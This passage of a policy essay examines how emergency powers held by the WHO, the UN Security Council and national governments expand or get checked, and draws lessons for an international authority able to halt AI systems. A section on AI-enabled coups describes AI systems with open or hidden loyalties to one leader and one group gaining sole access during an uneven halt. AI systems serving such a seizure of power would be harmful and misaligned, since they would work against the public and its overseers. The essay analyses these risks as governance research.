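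Her first doubt applies well to the WHO. *To tier or not to tier* suggests that the WHO's new "pandemic emergency" alert, added after Covid-19, is another ratchet. But member states adopted the alert by consensus and it compels nobody, so it looks more like a reform than an office holding on to power. Her second doubt is harder to settle with six cases, especially since Kreuder-Sonnen thinks that international emergency powers need at least the tacit consent of the strongest members. He also selected cases in which an organisation had taken new powers, so they can't show how often such powers become permanent.

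Monika Heupel, another contributor to *Emergency Politics After Globalization*, thinks the Security Council also limited opposition to its 2004 resolution by not punishing governments that ignored it and by giving outside experts and charities a role in carrying it out. She adds that the Council has made such general laws on only three subjects, so a power can become permanent and still be used rarely.

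An AI authority would probably find it easier to keep its powers than the Security Council did with its suspect list, because its orders would fall on companies and states, which arouse less sympathy than a person who has lost his savings without a hearing. If the authority stopped a dangerous system that everyone had seen, as the WHO helped to stop SARS, its members might willingly give it more power, which could be hard to take back. Kreuder-Sonnen notes that international organisations often need unanimity or a large majority to change their rules, so a few members who benefit from a new power can protect it. A sunset clause reverses this advantage, because the power expires unless its supporters find the votes to renew it.

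### Does having the power encourage its use?

Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen describe another danger, the "emergency trap". Once an office can respond to emergencies, it faces more pressure to treat new problems as emergencies and fewer obstacles to doing so. Each declaration can then justify a larger staff and wider powers. They point to the WHO, which declared its first global emergency within two years of its new powers taking effect, in response to H1N1 influenza, which was mostly mild.

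The WHO's later record does not fit this pattern well. It has declared only nine emergencies since the rules took effect, and critics more often accuse it of waiting too long. This may be because a declaration brings the Director-General a lot of criticism and little power. A president who can unlock new legal powers by declaring an emergency has much more to gain. An AI authority would face a serious risk of falling into the trap if its budget or influence grew during an emergency, and a smaller risk if each declaration used up part of a fixed yearly allowance of halts.

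### What national emergencies do to democracy

Governments have declared far more emergencies than international organisations have, so researchers have more national cases to compare. Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 in *Autocratization by Decree* (2021). They found that a country's democratic institutions were 75 per cent more likely to weaken while it was under a state of emergency. For example, if a democracy normally had a 4 per cent chance of such a decline in a given year, the chance during an emergency would be 7 per cent.

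This does not prove that emergency powers cause the decline. A war, an uprising or an economic collapse may lead a government to declare an emergency and also damage democracy directly. A leader who already plans to weaken the courts may declare an emergency as a first step. In that case the power makes the plan easier, but the leader might have found another way without it.

Natural disasters offer a somewhat cleaner test, because governments do not cause earthquakes to gain power. International studies of what emergency laws allow are "extremely scarce", according to *The architecture of emergency constitutions*, which introduced an index for comparing these laws across countries. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt later used such comparisons to study natural disasters and found that human rights suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency. They were surprised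 to find that disasters of similar severity also killed more people where the constitution gave the government greater emergency powers. Countries with strong emergency powers may differ in other ways that affect these results, but the study does not support the idea that wider powers save lives.

In the United States, a national emergency can outlast its cause. About 50 are in force, and the oldest dates from November 1979, when Iranian students were holding American diplomats hostage in Tehran. The hostages came home in 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency each year. Most of the 50 serve as the legal basis for sanctions on foreign governments and individuals, so the danger to Americans' own liberties is smaller than the number suggests.

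Congress had tried to prevent this. In the 1970s a Senate committee found that four old emergencies were still in force, one from the banking crisis of 1933. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended the powers based on them and made each new emergency expire after a year, but it let the president renew an emergency without Congress's approval. Congress could end an emergency by a majority vote in both chambers until the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that such votes need the president's signature. Since then, if the president vetoes the measure, Congress has needed a two-thirds vote in both chambers to end the emergency.

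Both chambers voted in 2019 to end President Trump's emergency on the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of the required two-thirds. Congress has ended only one emergency under the Act, the one over Covid-19, in 2023, when President Biden signed the resolution despite opposing it. The sunset did little because the president, who held the power, also decided whether to renew it.

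American courts have done more to limit what a president may do in an emergency. In April 2025 Trump declared that the country's trade deficits were an emergency and imposed tariffs on most of its trading partners under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Lower courts ruled against him, but the tariffs stayed in place during the appeals. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the law did not authorise tariffs. By then importers had paid well over $100 billion. The Court considered only whether the law allowed tariffs, not whether a trade deficit was really an emergency. Courts can judge what a law allows more easily than whether a danger is serious enough to count as an emergency.

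### When one side's systems keep running

An authority that can halt AI systems could also help someone seize power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how this might happen in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for Forethought. Anyone trying to take over a country has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. Advanced AI could do their work instead. The researchers worry about AI systems openly loyal to one leader, systems with hidden loyalties that are hard to detect, and a small group with sole access to the most powerful capabilities.

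An emergency halt could create that sole access if it stopped every developer but one. Suppose the rivals stop completely while the exempt developer continues at the recent pace of progress, with the length of task that models can complete doubling every four months. Its models could then handle tasks 2.8 times as long after a six-month halt, but less than 2 per cent longer after a three-day halt. A long, uneven halt is therefore much more dangerous than a short one.

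The exemption can also be public. The US government's June 2026 order to Anthropic explicitly applied only to foreigners. An international authority might exempt military systems, or a government project that claims to be working on safety. Kreuder-Sonnen found that the Security Council's anti-terrorism laws placed no new burden on the United States, because they copied its own laws, while some governments in developing countries used them against domestic opponents. The strongest members of an AI authority would probably also try to shape its emergency rules to put the burden on others.

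Having no emergency authority could be just as dangerous. If one company or government were using AI to prepare a takeover, an outside office with inspectors and a stop switch might be the only body able to interrupt it. Whether the authority would prevent or assist a seizure of power depends on who controls it and whether it can act against its most powerful members. Putting people of several nationalities at the switches, rather than automated systems, would help because people can refuse an obviously improper order.

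### Which safeguards have a record?

Giving an office the power to stop something, but not to run it, has worked well in aviation. After a DC-10 crashed in Chicago in May 1979, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the American DC-10 fleet on 6 June and let it fly again on 13 July. It grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 and lifted the order 20 months later. Both orders covered every airline that flew the aircraft, so no airline could use political connections to keep flying its own. The agency also ran no airline that could profit from the grounding. An AI authority could follow this example if it were barred from training models, taking a developer's weights or granting private exemptions. However, aviation regulators act against companies under their own country's laws, which is easier than stopping a superpower's AI programme.

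Sunset clauses have a mixed record. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act expired after two years, as scheduled. The Federal Reserve had to close several pandemic lending programmes in 2020 because the Treasury would not extend them. But in 2006 the US Congress made permanent 14 of the 16 Patriot Act surveillance powers that were about to expire. France's parliament extended the country's state of emergency six times, then wrote several of its powers into ordinary law before the emergency ended in 2017. A sunset clause forces a decision about whether to renew a power, and it protects the members best when the office that holds the power has no part in that decision.

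Outside review has corrected real abuses, but usually after long delays. Kadi waited 11 years, and American importers waited about ten months for the tariff ruling. Markus Patberg, writing in the same collection as Heupel, doubts that courts would enforce limits at the worst of a crisis, because judges fear obstructing a solution and often lack the information to judge it. The ombudsperson for the Security Council's list is a more promising model for AI. The ombudsperson can examine one case without striking down the whole system, and the resulting recommendation takes effect unless the political body unites against it. An AI authority would need to cut the 60-day deadline to a few days.

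South Korea very quickly reversed an emergency and removed the president who declared it. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at about 10:30 pm on 3 December 2024 and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. The constitution obliges a president to lift martial law if a majority of all members demand it. Legislators climbed fences to get in, and at about 1 am the 190 present voted unanimously to end it. Yoon complied before dawn, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April. The legislature could act because it needed no one's permission to meet and the soldiers did not use enough force to stop it.

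Removal can also be misused. In 2002 the United States pressed for the dismissal of José Bustani, the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whom members had unanimously re-elected two years earlier. Members removed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation, but he did not get his job back. An official who can be removed this way may be afraid to order a stop against a powerful member. Removing the head of an AI authority should therefore require stated grounds and the votes of most members, with abstentions counting against removal, a rule under which Bustani would have kept his job.
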